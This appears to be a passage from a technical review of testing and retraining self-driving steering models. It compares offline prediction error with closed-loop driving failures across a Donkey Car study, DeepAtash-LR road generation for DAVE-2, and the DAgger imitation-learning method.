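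The experiment used a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and a simulated copy of it. The real track was printed on a mat and was 11 metres long, and the car reached at most 1.4 metres per second. To make the models fail, the researchers altered the camera images during driving with 18 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. For comparison, they took 18 scenarios per model from laps that the models completed with unaltered images.

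| Car and model | Failures with a large offline error | Safe scenarios with a small offline error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |

(One cell in the paper gives 16 of 18 for the physical Chauffeur's failures, but the column totals and the text both imply 18.)

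When the researchers averaged the error over whole scenarios instead, as in the original study, the offline test caught only 7 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from which images they used.

The nine false alarms on the physical car show why a large offline error can be harmless. In one, the human took a bend too fast and then corrected the car's path on a straight section, where the model steered almost straight ahead. In another, the model began a left turn a few frames before the human did. Both the human's steering and the model's kept the car on the track.

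The replication is good evidence that closed-loop failures have visible causes in the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence that offline error can predict those failures, because the researchers knew which three seconds to examine only after the car failed. A developer comparing two models on a stored recording would not know which seconds to examine.

The choice of scenarios also made agreement between offline error and driving failures more likely. All the failures had altered images and all the safe scenarios had unaltered ones, so the study included no case in which the car drove safely despite an altered image. A large offline error would be most likely to raise a false alarm in such cases, and retraining is supposed to make them more common.

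Researchers have kept looking for offline measures that better predict driving performance. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treats it as unclear whether current offline evaluation reflects performance on the road. It proposes a new measure that works on stored data without detailed information about the surrounding traffic.

### Retraining on roads the model could not drive

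Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024) give the clearest example of offline error and driving performance moving in different directions after retraining, in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a test generator called DeepAtash-LR to find roads that a DAVE-2 model could not stay on. Instead of altering images, DeepAtash-LR builds new roads in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics.

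A developer first chooses the kind of road to look for, such as by the number of turns and how sharp the sharpest bend is. The program starts from random roads, repeatedly modifies them, and keeps varied examples that match the description and make the car leave its lane. A simple statistical model saves time by predicting which roads are worth simulating.

The researchers first trained DAVE-2 on images from 40 random roads, with the simulator's autopilot providing the steering angles. The model completed all ten of its test roads. To retrain it, they added 80% of the generated roads to the original training data, continued training, and tested the model on the other 20%. They did this separately for three pairs of road features and repeated each retraining ten times.

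| Features used to choose the roads | MSE on original test roads | Original test roads completed | MSE on generated test roads | Generated test roads completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend, position in lane | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 99% | 0.0150 → 0.0095 | 0% → 75% |
| Sharpest bend, number of turns | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 93% | 0.0301 → 0.0139 | 0% → 57% |
| Number of turns, variation in steering | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 100% → 100% | 0.0222 → 0.0159 | 0% → 58% |

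In a closed-loop test, the failure rate on the generated roads fell from 100% to between 25% and 43%, a large improvement. The model still handled almost all the original roads. The paper gives only failure rates, not the number of failures.

On the original roads, the MSE halved in all three cases, but in two of those cases the model completed fewer roads than before. The drop to 93% means that the retrained model failed, on average, on 0.7 of the ten roads it had previously completed. Zohdinasab and colleagues found no statistically significant decline, so the drop may be due to chance. The completion rate also could not have risen, because it started at 100%. Even so, someone who saw only the MSE would have expected clearly better driving on those roads, and there was no sign of it.

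On the generated roads, the version whose MSE fell by the largest percentage (54%) had the lowest completion rate, and the version with the lowest final MSE had the highest. Offline error was therefore still informative on these roads, but the percentage reduction from retraining, which most retraining studies report, was not.

The gain on generated roads is hard to interpret because the experiment compares only the model before and after retraining. The team did not train a second model on the same number of new random roads, or give a model extra training on the old data. They ran another generator, DeepHyperion-CS, to evaluate the search, and it found about 60 times fewer failures with the chosen features, but they did not retrain on its roads.

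Selection may also explain part of the rise to 57–75%. Every generated test road was one that this particular model had failed on, so its starting score was zero by definition. If the model had left some of those roads only narrowly, a copy trained with a different random seed might have completed them without seeing any new data. Testing such a copy would show how much of the rise came from training on the generated roads. The training and test roads also came from the same searches, which modify earlier roads to make new ones, so some test roads may have been similar in shape to training roads.

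### Asking the expert where the model goes wrong

Images of a sharper bend recorded by an autopilot that drives carefully show a new situation, but still from a good position on the road. A model that enters the bend badly will receive images from worse positions. Dataset aggregation (DAgger) addresses this by collecting training data from the positions the model itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), seven years before the first test generators for steering networks.

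Their starting point was the way errors multiply. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as measured on images from an expert's drive. Over T steps, one would expect εT mistakes. But if the first mistake takes the car somewhere that the training data never covered, the model may get every later step wrong as well. The expected number of mistakes is then about

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT² / 2

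Suppose two models have the same offline error rate of 0.1%. Over 100 steps of driving, a model that recovers at once makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and one that never recovers makes about 5.

DAgger begins like ordinary training, with an expert driving and a model learning from the recording. In the next round the model drives, while the expert provides the correct steering angle for each image the model encounters. The program adds these images and angles to all the earlier data and trains a new model, which drives in the following round. In early rounds the expert can take over part of the time, because a poor first model might spend most of its drive in places a better one would never visit.

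Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the models has a total cost at most about uTε above the expert's. ε is the lowest average error that a single model could achieve on the images collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one mistake can add to this cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

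They tested the method in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The model was far simpler than DAVE-2. Five times a second, it calculated the steering directly from the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image, with no hidden layers. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images, with steering from a human expert.

After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it didn't fall at all. A model trained on equal amounts of data from the expert's own laps did not improve with more data, because those laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovery. This comparison holds the amount of data constant, which the DeepTest and DeepAtash-LR experiments did not. But the kart trained and raced on the same track, so the test measured recovery, not performance on new roads.

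Transforming recorded images and running DAgger correct different weaknesses. Adding fog to a recorded image changes how the road looks from the position the human driver held. DAgger adds images from the positions that the model's own mistakes lead to, in whatever weather and light the car meets. NVIDIA's shifted images with corrected steering angles also show new positions, but these are drawn from a fixed distribution and don't depend on the model's mistakes.

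The need for recovery data also depends on the model. In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, adding disturbed steering to the training data raised the number of trips completed in the new town from one to five for a model trained on images from one camera, but lowered it from two to one for a model trained on images from three. Training on three cameras instead of one had little effect overall, though testing on three made offline error much more informative.

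DAgger is easiest in simulation, where a controller that knows the car's exact position can supply a steering angle for every image. On a real road, a faulty model has to drive while a person indicates how they would have steered, without feeling the car respond to their steering. A safety driver can take over, but then the car no longer reaches the situations where the model fails.

In the 2025 simulator study of image perturbations, the model drove while a controller supplied the steering commands used as training labels. This amounts to one round of DAgger with image transformations added, so the gains could come from the altered images or from the new positions the car reached.

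The real-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues helps separate the two because its retraining set contained no new positions. Its success suggests that altered images alone can improve closed-loop driving when a model's main problem is poor recognition of the road.
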